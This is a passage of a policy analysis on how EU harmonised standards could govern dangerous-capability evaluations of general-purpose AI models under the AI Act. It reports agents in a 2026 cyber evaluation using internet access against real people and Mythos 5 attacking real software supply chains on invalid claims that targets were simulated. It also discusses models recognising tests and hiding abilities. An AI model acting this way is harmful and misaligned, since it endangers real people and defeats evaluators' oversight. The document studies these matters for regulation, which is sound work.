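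These low numbers partly reflect which benchmarks the study used. Prandi and colleagues chose general benchmarks, most of which companies often cite in public, and acknowledge that developers also use specialised and often confidential tests. Their survey of developers' documents listed a biology benchmark from SecureBio that OpenAI and Anthropic both used, but it was not among the six in the study. Some of the high numbers are doubtful too. By their count, 88.2 percent of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, but this includes every question about hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 percent, tested whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

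The study shows that JTC 21 could not cover the Code's four risks by putting the best-known public benchmarks in an annex, though it doesn't show that nobody tests for dangerous capabilities. The committee would need the specialised tests, which the organisations that own them often have good reasons to keep private.

### How the same answers can give different scores

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, used more specialised material. They selected 1,188 items from 19 public safety benchmarks, sorted them under the Code's four risks and ran them on 18 models. They presented each item in its original form, in several altered versions (for example, reworded or in a different tone), and inside an invented workplace scenario with documents and a conversation history. They excluded the original versions from the final score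 because the models might have seen them during training.

The results depended heavily on whether the researchers averaged a model's scores across all altered versions of an item or counted only its worst answer. Counting only the worst answer lowered the models' scores by 14 to 37 points out of 100. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B both averaged about 72, but Gemma scored 50 and Llama 36 when only the worst answers counted.

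A standard would have to choose one of these rules, and that choice would determine whether the two models count as equally safe. Using the worst answer seems better when one failure is enough to cause serious harm, such as a model giving someone instructions for a nerve agent. But the worst of 20 answers will usually be worse than the worst of five, so the standard would also have to set the number of versions.

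The researchers' dashboard also lets users decide how much a model's general capability should count against it. The formula is

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where *s* is the safety score, *c* is a general capability score and *w* is the weight on capability, from 0 to 1. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets 80 if *w* is 0, about 57 if *w* is 0.5, and 40 if *w* is 1. No experiment can determine the right value of *w*, because it depends on how much one worries about a well-behaved model that could do a lot of damage.

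Grading was more reliable than rewriting the test items. Two language models graded the answers to questions that had no fixed solution, and on a small sample they agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. A human checker judged that 83 percent of a sample of rewritten items still tested the original harm, but only 67 percent of the items on harmful manipulation did.

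Emmerson and colleagues warn that their index does not measure legal compliance. It mainly measures how models respond to harmful requests, so a model that refuses to help with a cyber-attack scores well even if it would be very good at one. The method could help a company test its safeguards, but a standard would need other tests for what the model can do with the safeguards switched off.

### How much testing is enough

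A standard should also help a provider decide when it can stop testing. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, approach this through the EU principle of proportionality, which limits what a regulator may demand. Several of them work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity, and the article grew out of workshops the Office organised.

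Under this principle, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues propose judging this by whether the evaluation is realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes in performance, specific to the risk, and scientifically rigorous. An evaluation is necessary if every less burdensome evaluation would be less informative, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh the information it provides.

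They apply this to three published tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and gives the model a lot of help, including the sections of code where testers have planted a flaw. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work, but testers have to set up several systems. CyberGym covers many more real flaws and appears to be the most expensive. Each offers something the others can't provide at the same cost, so a committee that picked only one would either overburden providers of weak models or test strong models too lightly.

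Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with the less burdensome test, which gives the model a lot of help, and moving to a harder one if the model passes or there are other signs of risk. A model that clearly fails with that help is unlikely to succeed without it. JTC 21 could write this sequence into a standard, but it would struggle to set the numbers. Mougan and colleagues find no established method for setting the minimum amount of information, deciding when two tests are equally informative, or weighing information against burden. The AI Office would probably help to assess any standard on this subject, and some of its staff think the science behind such thresholds is still missing.

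### How hard the testers try

A capability test measures a model together with its scaffolding, meaning its tools and instructions, and the time it has. The trade body techUK notes in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* that scaffolding remains a key factor in what the most advanced systems can do. Two teams can therefore run the same tasks on the same model with different scaffolding and get different results, without either making a mistake.

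The time limit can matter just as much. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber test so far, is a simulated company network that a model has to break into. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 15 hours, the model would have succeeded in at most six. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, with a median of 42.6 hours, so a one-day limit would have left it with at most five successes. A standard with a reasonable-looking time limit could therefore have cut both success rates from 100 percent to half or less.

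A standard that fixed the time, tools and number of attempts would make results much more repeatable, but every laboratory could then underestimate a model's capabilities in the same way. A better clause might require the company to keep increasing the effort until doing so makes little difference to the results. The AI Office could check the curve of results against effort, and the rule would still make sense when models and tools improved. This testing would cost more, though, and some models' results might keep improving beyond the point where the company could afford to continue.

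Realistic tools can also make a test dangerous. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, AISI gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of the tests before resuming most of its work.

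A standard could turn these changes into requirements and fill the Code's gap on how to contain tests. The drafters would have to decide how much realism to give up, because a model tested without internet access has fewer tools than the attacker it stands in for.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. The test was easier to recognise because it followed a fixed, published procedure, which is normally desirable in a standard. The EU has since added tests on public roads.

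AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A model can consider this without changing what it does. Anthropic came closer to measuring the effect on behaviour by looking inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

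cheema objects that Anthropic provides little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A regulator would need to know both. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results are too optimistic, and a model that hides its abilities will look less capable than it is.

A model can also behave worse because it believes it is in a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident from the July evaluation in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through their software supply chain. In simulated replications, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat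 such behaviour as important evidence, even if the model thought nothing was real.

That recommendation would make a good clause in a standard, and an official could check whether a company had followed it. A standard could also require companies to report how often the model recognised the test and to compare its behaviour in those runs with its behaviour in the others. It could not require them to use a test that no model recognises, because nobody knows how to guarantee that.

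Putting test tasks in a harmonised standard would probably make them easier for models to recognise. After the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on disclosure, JTC 21 could hardly keep an annex of tasks secret. The next generation of models could then train on the annex and any worked solutions posted online. For biological weapons, the questions might be too dangerous to publish. A standard could instead specify how to create new tasks for each evaluation, but companies would then use different tasks, which would make their results harder to compare.

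### Tests that expire

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations. AISI meanwhile built harder networks. One of them, Zero Energy, developed with the security firm SpecterOps, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

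AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared on 1 December, less than eight months after the announcement about The Last Ones. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the new network, and the two models solved it the first time AISI used it. The institute's chief executive said AISI had expected the network to last a lot longer.

The result is limited because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. None of this makes the test a better candidate for a standard. If JTC 21 had put Zero Energy into an annex, correcting the setup error would have required a formal amendment.

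Zero Energy also went almost directly from too hard to too easy. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. By the criteria of Mougan and colleagues, the success rate is now little use for comparing the strongest models. Time and cost still distinguish them. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A standard that required the cost of success as well as the success rate would stay useful somewhat longer.

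Some other tests are still hard enough to measure further improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, the security company's test on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the Easy challenges and 39 percent of the Hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the Easy challenges and 17 percent of the Hard ones. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores is small, but the labels evidently did not match what was difficult for that model. A committee that included harder tests to prepare for future models might therefore misjudge which tests are harder.

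METR's estimate of the pace of progress allows a rough calculation. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on largely software-related tasks. If that pace continued throughout the 38 months that EN 18286 took from request to adoption, the calculation would be:

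- 38 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 10.6 doublings
- 2^(38/3.6) ≈ 1,500

If the trend continued, a time horizon of 27 hours, about the longest that Kinniment and colleagues report for public models, would grow to roughly 40,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work. This is only an illustration, because the trend may slow down and METR's tasks are not cyber-attacks.

The 38 months also overstate the problem, because JTC 21 could replace the tests while drafting. Changes become much harder after the draft goes to public enquiry, particularly under the accelerated procedure. EN 18286 took 12 months to go from enquiry draft to citation. At the pace METR reports, time horizons would grow about tenfold in that time and keep growing until the next revision. AISI's hardest test stopped being informative after one new generation of models, so a test fixed at the enquiry stage would be unlikely to still be informative by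 the time providers could rely on it.

An old test can still help rule out danger. If a model can't break into the weakly defended network of The Last Ones, it probably can't break into Zero Energy. A standard could include a fixed test as a first screen and require harder tests only of models that pass it. But a failure is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed and the model was not hiding what it can do.

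### Three designs, with a sample clause for each

JTC 21 could write a process standard, a method standard, or a short standard that refers to a list of tests kept elsewhere. The three sample clauses below are invented and all deal with cyber offence.

A **process standard** specifies how a company has to plan, run and document its evaluations:

> Before testing, the provider shall record the tools, the time limit and the number of attempts it will allow, and explain why they match the attacker in its risk scenario. It shall then keep doubling the number of attempts until a doubling raises the success rate by less than five percentage points, or justify stopping earlier.

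This clause would outlast most models, since it doesn't mention any particular test. It also improves on Appendix 3 of the Code by giving officials a number to check. However, the company still chooses the tasks and the attacker, so it could follow the clause with 40 tasks unlike any real attack and learn very little.

A **method standard** fixes the test itself:

> The provider shall run the model, with its safeguards switched off, on the 40 tasks in Annex B. The provider shall give the model the tools in Annex C and allow 50 attempts per task, each lasting up to 24 hours. The provider shall report the share of tasks the model completes at least once.

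Anyone could check compliance with this clause, and results would be much easier to compare between companies. But the full test could take up to 48,000 hours of running time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost on Zero Energy, that would cost very roughly half a million dollars, which would matter little to OpenAI but would matter to a small developer. The tasks would also be public, and the 24-hour limit would have cut off more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy. The annex would also start to go out of date before anyone could use it.

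A **reference-list standard** would be short and stable, with the tests in a separate document:

> The provider shall use at least two cyber-offence tests from the current edition of the reference list. At least one shall be a test that no model had passed when that edition was published.

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, make a similar division. They fix eight dimensions to evaluate, such as safety and human oversight, but let the tests vary with the type of system. They also retire a benchmark, no longer counting its result, if its measured contamination reaches 0.40. A European list could retire tests in the same way, and it could include tests whose tasks remain secret. Raza and colleagues have not yet validated their framework in practice, and they don't intend it to replace legal conformity assessment.

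The evaluation duty in Article 55(1)(a) has several parts, and the three designs would cover different ones.

| Part of the duty | Process standard | Method standard | Reference-list standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Standardised protocols" | Yes, for planning, running and recording tests | Yes, including the test itself | Yes, for choosing tests; the list supplies the rest |
| Standardised "tools" | No, only the reasons for choosing them | Yes | Only through the list |
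| "Reflecting the state of the art" | Partly, by making the company review and justify its methods | At the time of drafting, and less each month | Yes, as long as someone updates the list |
| Conducting adversarial testing | Who does it, when and with what access | A fixed set of attacks, but not new ones | Current attacks, if the list includes them |
| Documenting adversarial testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

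A provider that followed a process standard would still have to defend its choice of tools and tasks. The method standard would offer the widest presumption of conformity, but it would increasingly protect companies that used obsolete tests. In theory, the reference list is the best of the options in the table.

### The legal trouble with a list kept elsewhere

If the reference list changed after the Commission cited the standard, the presumption of conformity would extend to tests that the Commission had never assessed and the national standards bodies had never commented on. Harmonised standards therefore normally refer to a dated edition of any other document they make binding. A dated reference would solve the legal problem but leave providers with a list as old as the standard.

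If the AI Office kept the list of tests, the Commission would in effect be writing technical rules that give a presumption of conformity. If the Office could change the list by itself, it would bypass the conditions for common specifications, and a company that objected to a new test would have a good argument in court.

An outside body would be freer to move quickly, and AISI and METR have the necessary expertise. But AISI belongs to a government outside the EU, and METR is an American nonprofit. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice ruled that EU institutions can't hand broad discretionary powers to outside bodies, and deciding which tests represent the state of the art involves a lot of discretion.

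CEN and CENELEC are also outside bodies, but when the Court held in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, it relied partly on the Commission's role in initiating, managing and monitoring the process. The Commission would lose much of that control over a list that changed after citation.

JTC 21 could keep the list itself and amend it every year, with the Commission assessing and citing each new edition. This is probably the safest option legally. But if each amendment took as long as EN 18286 did to go from enquiry to citation, the newest tests on the list would always be about a year old.

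The standard could also limit what the presumption covers. A provider that chose its tests from the current list would be presumed to have followed a proper procedure for choosing them, but not to have used adequate tests. This would make it a process standard, with the list serving as evidence of the state of the art, and the AI Office could still ask for better tests. This approach is likely to survive a legal challenge because it gives the list so little legal force.

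### How other fields standardise immature methods

Other fields sometimes write a standard before they have a settled test. Engineers would need more than 100,000 years of operation to show by testing alone that flight-control software fails less than once in a billion hours. DO-178C, the main aviation software standard, therefore sets objectives for how engineers plan, write, review and test software. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, allows laboratories to develop their own methods but requires them to validate those methods and evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements.

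Medical devices are an even closer parallel. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate the risks, reduce them and keep records. It lets them set their own criteria for acceptable risk, much as the Code lets providers set their own risk tiers. The Commission has cited the European version as a harmonised standard, so process rules can support a presumption of conformity even where no single test would suit every product. EN 18286 has done the same within the AI Act.

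These examples show that evaluation science is mature enough to support some standards. JTC 21 could write useful clauses now on planning tests, increasing the effort put into them, reporting uncertainty, handling signs that a model has recognised a test, and containing the model while it runs. It could also add a fixed screening test for weaker models.

A process standard may not be enough on its own. In aviation, medical devices and laboratory testing, process rules usually work alongside outside checks. Aviation authorities approve aircraft before they carry passengers, independent bodies inspect the makers of riskier medical devices, and accreditation bodies assess laboratories. Crashes and injuries also eventually show which processes were inadequate. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to certify a general-purpose model before its release, and the Code lets companies go without external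 evaluators if they can justify it. Under a process standard, the main check on whether a company had chosen the right tests would be the AI Office's small enforcement unit.

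## Who drafts the Code and who drafts standards

Thirteen independent experts chosen by the AI Office wrote the Code of Practice in just over nine months. JTC 21 would write any harmonised standard. National standards bodies choose its experts, and the public can't look up who those experts work for.

| | Code of Practice | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Independent chairs and vice-chairs | Experts in JTC 21's working groups |
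| Who can comment | Registered participants, on each draft | JTC 21 throughout; everyone else during the public enquiry |
| What the public can see | All three drafts and the drafters' names | The enquiry draft, and the final text once the Commission has cited it |
| What stays confidential | The drafters' discussions | Working drafts, minutes and members' employers |
| Who decides | The chairs settle the text, the Commission assesses it, and companies choose whether to sign | National members approve the text, and the Commission chooses whether to cite it |
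| Who can challenge the result | No formal objection procedure, but a company can refuse to sign | A member state or the European Parliament can formally object |

### How the experts wrote the Code

In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed untested legal rules for large AI models. It proposed codes of conduct, which European standards could later complement. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states had included codes for these models in their official positions. Codes of practice apparently entered the Act through this paper, during the final closed-door negotiations.

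The AI Office invited people to take part on 30 July 2024 and received 427 submissions to its first consultation. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting that September, and Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) puts the final number of stakeholders at more than 1,400. To join, companies had to operate in the EU or plan to, and civil society groups needed a presence there. Academics and other experts could take part from anywhere.

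One of the four working groups dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with assessing systemic risks, reducing them by technical means, and managing them within a company. The Safety and Security chapter combines the work of these three. Each group had unpaid chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote the drafts. Most of them came from institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and universities in Montréal and Ottawa.

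The drafts appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The second came only five weeks after the first and ran to 66 pages, up from 36, so a small organisation would have struggled to keep up. After another round of comments, the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

The chairs could work this fast partly because, unlike JTC 21, they didn't need consensus. They sometimes adopted rules that most participants disliked.

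They still depended on the AI Office, which set the timetable, gave them legal advice and later helped to assess the result. They also needed companies to sign. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi told Jahangir (2025), in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, that the Commission was under pressure to show that the AI Act did not hold back innovation, and that signatures were the best way to do so. This gave the large developers leverage that campaign groups and academics lacked.

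### Complaints from both sides

Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Other participants met the chairs mainly in four plenary sessions, where only a few people could speak, although anyone could ask for a separate meeting. The Act gives some support to this unequal treatment, since Article 56(3) allows the AI Office to invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process".

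Many civil society groups complained that they had little chance to shape the outcome. Jahangir recounts that a group of MEPs also accused the Commission of allowing the last-minute removal of public transparency measures and weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. Bertuzzi, who had spoken to people on all sides, found that the providers were the unhappiest of all, while civil society was "mildly happy".

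The providers did not get everything they wanted. External evaluation, which Verfassungsblog singles out as controversial, stayed in the final text. It is hard to tell how much they did get, because the drafts show what changed but not who asked for each change or why the chairs agreed. The chairs have signed a declaration that forbids them to reveal details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

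### Who sits in JTC 21

JTC 21's online platform shows which national standards body appointed an expert, but not the expert's employer. A code of conduct also restricts the committee's members from revealing other participants' names or employers. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that complained to the European Ombudsman, argues that a few large technology companies dominate the work.

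The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it had no official statistics on this. It cited a 2025 survey by JTC 21 in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The full results are on the members' platform, so outsiders can't check how many people answered or how they were categorised.

The survey and the complaint could both be right. A self-employed consultant might count as independent while working mainly for a large AI company, which is presumably why the Observatory wanted consultants to name their clients. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. ETUC, the trade union confederation, reported in September 2025 that the internal draft on risk management had received more than 1,300 comments and the one on quality management more than 1,100. A company that can pay someone to attend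 every meeting on these comments will affect the text more than a charity whose expert has one free afternoon a month.

JTC 21 has made a serious effort to include weaker groups. In January 2023 it set up a task group on inclusiveness, which an ETUC representative has chaired from the start. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment standards. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. Other civil society organisations, such as 5Rights and Algorithm Audit, also take part.

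The EU pays for some of this. According to the European Commission, ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, but the money must cover standards in every field, from toys to machinery. These organisations can argue in working groups for changes to a standard, but the national members vote on the finished text.

KAN (2025), a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, still sees major obstacles for groups without a commercial interest. It welcomed the Commission's plans to guarantee a minimum level of participation and strengthen voting rights. According to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article from the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, the Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation regulation also aims to open the system to more stakeholders.

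### Whether the people who test frontier models would join

Most people who know how to test for dangerous capabilities work at AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, government institutes such as the UK's AISI, or specialist evaluators such as METR and Irregular. They have had little reason to join JTC 21 because none of its current projects covers this kind of testing.

The large developers could easily join JTC 21, because they have European offices and can apply through the national standards bodies there. They would also have a strong motive, since a standard cited in the Official Journal would shift the burden of proof to the AI Office. But JTC 21 would then depend on the companies whose models it wanted to test. The developers know best which tests are informative, and they could favour the ones they know their next model will pass.

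AISI's staff could take part through the British Standards Institution, which is still a member of CEN and CENELEC, although EU law gives it no vote on standards the Commission has requested. The EU's own specialists at the AI Office question companies about their tests, but they attend JTC 21 only as observers and so can't write the clauses on testing.

Specialist evaluators would find it hardest to help draft the standards, because they are small, several are American, and drafting would take years of mostly unpaid work. A European group of evaluators could apply for liaison status, which lets an outside organisation follow and contribute to the drafting. JTC 21 has granted this status to AIRISE, a network of 14 organisations that promotes AI in manufacturing. The standards bodies could also use some of their EU grants to pay evaluators as subcontractors.

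CEN and CENELEC's copyright rules might deter evaluators even then. Experts assign the two bodies the rights to exploit their contributions, and can keep using the material themselves only if this doesn't harm the common work. An evaluator whose business depends on a set of secret test tasks would be unwise to contribute them. It could still help with clauses on elicitation or record-keeping, where it has less to lose. It might also have an interest in the outcome, because a standard that required more external testing would bring it customers.

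The Code's drafters had fewer of these problems. The AI Office could appoint chairs from Stanford or Montréal directly, and the meetings were almost entirely online. If the Commission wants the same people to help with a standard, it will probably have to pay them and ask for much less of their time.

### Two rulings on private standards

#### James Elliott

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, but the Court of Justice has treated some of their work as law since *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14) in 2016. An Irish builder had sued a supplier because crushed rock used beneath a Dublin youth centre contained pyrite, which swelled and damaged the building. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such materials, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret that standard.

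The Court held that it could interpret a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published, because such a standard forms part of EU law. If the AI Office and a provider disagreed over what "sufficient attempts" meant in a cited standard on model evaluation, the Court would therefore make the final decision, not JTC 21. Its judges have no special knowledge of model evaluation, which is another reason for the drafters to write precise clauses.

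The ruling also made the Commission responsible for "detailed monitoring" of the work. In response, the Commission revised its guidance and its template for requests, and moved citations from the communications series of the Official Journal to the legislation series.

#### Public.Resource.Org

If standards are law, people should be able to read them. In 2018 two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four CEN standards on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused because disclosure would harm CEN's commercial interests, according to *Is it really all about the money*, an article on the future of European standardisation. The national standards bodies sell standards, and copyright protects those sales.

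The General Court sided with the Commission, but in March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the ruling left open whether the EU has to publish the standards in full or only release them on request, and whether copyright still protects them.

In Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024), CEN and CENELEC insist that copyright still applies and can limit what people do with a document they obtain. The nonprofits' lawyers, by contrast, expected the ruling to stop national bodies from selling these standards and to force "a full reset" of the system. If sales collapsed, someone else would have to pay for the work, most likely the EU and large companies.

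#### The challenge from ISO and IEC

CEN and CENELEC often build on texts from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, which also sell their standards. In December 2024 ISO and IEC sued the Commission in the General Court (T-631/24). According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025), they argue that the Commission failed to consult them before disclosure, did not examine whether the public interest extends to international standards as well as harmonised ones, and ignored possible damage to international relations. The General Court does not appear to have ruled yet.

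The case could affect the AI Act, because JTC 21 is developing its standard on logging jointly with ISO and IEC. If the two bodies won, the Commission might have to consult them before releasing a jointly developed standard. If they lost, they might become less willing to share their work. JTC 21 could avoid the dispute by writing a standard on dangerous capabilities from scratch, but that would take longer.

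### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Neither ruling covers the years before the Commission cites a standard. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one of its working groups. In July, still without an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in the EU institutions. The Commission replied in August that it didn't hold the documents.

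The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the inquiry, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with the recent case law. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the result, but maintained that the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content.

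Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude AI companies and deprive JTC 21 of expertise it needs. This objection is a good argument against barring people with an interest, but a weak one against disclosing who they are. The Commission said only that the effect of disclosure on the standards bodies' business model would need assessment.

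In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked whether the Commission could legally require the standards bodies to be more open.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the case in November without finding maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews their standards properly before approving them. She also made non-binding suggestions for more openness, which her office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

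A request for general-purpose models would be a good opportunity to act on them. The current request already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they ensure balanced participation. In the new one, the Commission could also require them to publish members' employers. CEN and CENELEC might refuse the request over this, but they would then have to explain why the public may know who wrote the Code but not the standard that replaces it.

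### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Suppose a JTC 21 standard allowed a company to release a model only if the model broke into a simulated hospital network in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. Testers could measure the success rate, but no experiment could show that 5 percent is the right limit, because that depends on how much danger people will accept in return for the model's benefits.

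Critics object to leaving such decisions to private bodies. The European consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC argue in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that the AI Act shows how blurred the line has become between what belongs in legislation and what can be delegated. They want a system that delegates no law-making. The European Ombudsman also noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights.

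The usual reply is that public authorities control the start and the end of the process. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, explains that the member states approve each standardisation request. Once a standard is written, the Commission can refuse to cite it. The brief also finds the procedure for common specifications unclear, so having the Commission write the rules itself would not necessarily make them more open.

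This reply is only partly convincing. The Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content, provided the standard was developed properly and matches the law. Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so the Commission would have little to check a 5 percent limit against. It would also be reluctant to reject a standard after three years of work, with companies waiting for it.

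Standards bodies have always made some judgements of this kind. For example, the limit on how much shock may pass through a bicycle helmet reflects a view about acceptable injury. But accident records show whether that limit is reasonable, and the wearer bears most of the risk. There are no comparable records for AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, and the patients who would be harmed have no say in which model a company releases.

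The Code also leaves this judgement to private bodies, because each company sets its own risk tiers and has a direct financial interest in where they fall. A standards committee with members from many countries and a public enquiry would be better, even with its present secrecy. A process standard would change little, because companies would still set their own limits.

The Commission could instead propose the limits itself in the standardisation request. The member states would then have to approve them before JTC 21 started work, which would give elected governments more control than they have under the Code. A provider might object that the Commission was adding limits that the Act doesn't contain, and if a court agreed, only the legislators could set them.

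## What happens to the Code when a standard is published

The AI Act has no clause that ends the Code of Practice. The closest provision is Article 55(2), which lets providers rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published". This wording doesn't specify which publication counts, whether a standard on one of the article's four duties ends reliance on the Code for the other three, or what a company can still do with the Code afterwards. Article 53(4) uses the same words, so the same questions arise for the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright.

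No court has interpreted the phrase, and legal commentators have mostly passed over it. The bluntest view is in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #15* (2024), which predicts that standards "will trump the codes of practice" but expects companies that follow a code only to "consider" changing to the standard. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes the Code as an interim instrument. It also expected an approved Code to give a presumption of conformity, which the EU's legislators have since ruled out. Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) quotes the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, who thinks that many of the most consequential provisions on these models "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation", and this provision is surely one of them.

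### Which publication counts

CEN and CENELEC would first publish the text of a standard on model evaluation. Some months later, if the Commission assessed the standard favourably, a reference to it would appear in the Official Journal.

Read literally, Article 55(2) points to the earlier date. Under the definition that accompanies the text of the EU AI Act, a harmonised standard is a European standard adopted on the basis of a Commission request, so a standard is harmonised as soon as the standards bodies adopt it, even if the Commission never cites it. The European Commission also uses "published" for this step in its FAQ, where it promises to review the standards after their publication. Where the legislators meant publication in the Official Journal, they said so. Article 40(1), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, gives the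 presumption of conformity to standards "the references of which have been published" there.

The next sentence of Article 55(2) weakens this argument a good deal. It grants the presumption to providers that comply with "European harmonised standards", again without mentioning the Official Journal, although under Article 40(1) only a standard cited there has that effect. The drafters evidently used "harmonised standard" as shorthand for one that the Commission has cited, so the term should have the same meaning in the paragraph's first sentence.

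The literal reading would also leave a period in which companies could rely on neither the Code nor a standard. Three months passed between the adoption of EN 18286 and its citation. If it had been a standard on model evaluation, signatories would have lost the Code in July and had no presumption of conformity until October. If the Commission had refused to cite it, they would have lost the Code permanently without gaining the presumption. Two private bodies would in effect have ended a right granted by the Act by adopting a text that no public authority had approved.

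Recital 117, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, suggests a third possible date. It ties the presumption to a standard that is both "published and assessed as suitable", and the AI Office makes the assessment. Since the recital lists publication and assessment separately, "published" here probably means published by CEN and CENELEC. But the recital deals with when the presumption starts, which it ties to the later step, the assessment.

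The AI Office's finding would also probably come at nearly the same time as the Commission's citation of the standard. Under Article 3(47) of the EU AI Act, references to the AI Office count as references to the Commission, and the Commission would be unlikely to cite a standard that its own office had found unsuitable.

Citation is the best reading of the three. It gives every provider the same public date and ensures the Code does not lose its effect before the standard takes effect. The Commission could remove most of the doubt by adding a sentence to its guidelines, though that sentence would not bind a court.

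### One duty or all four

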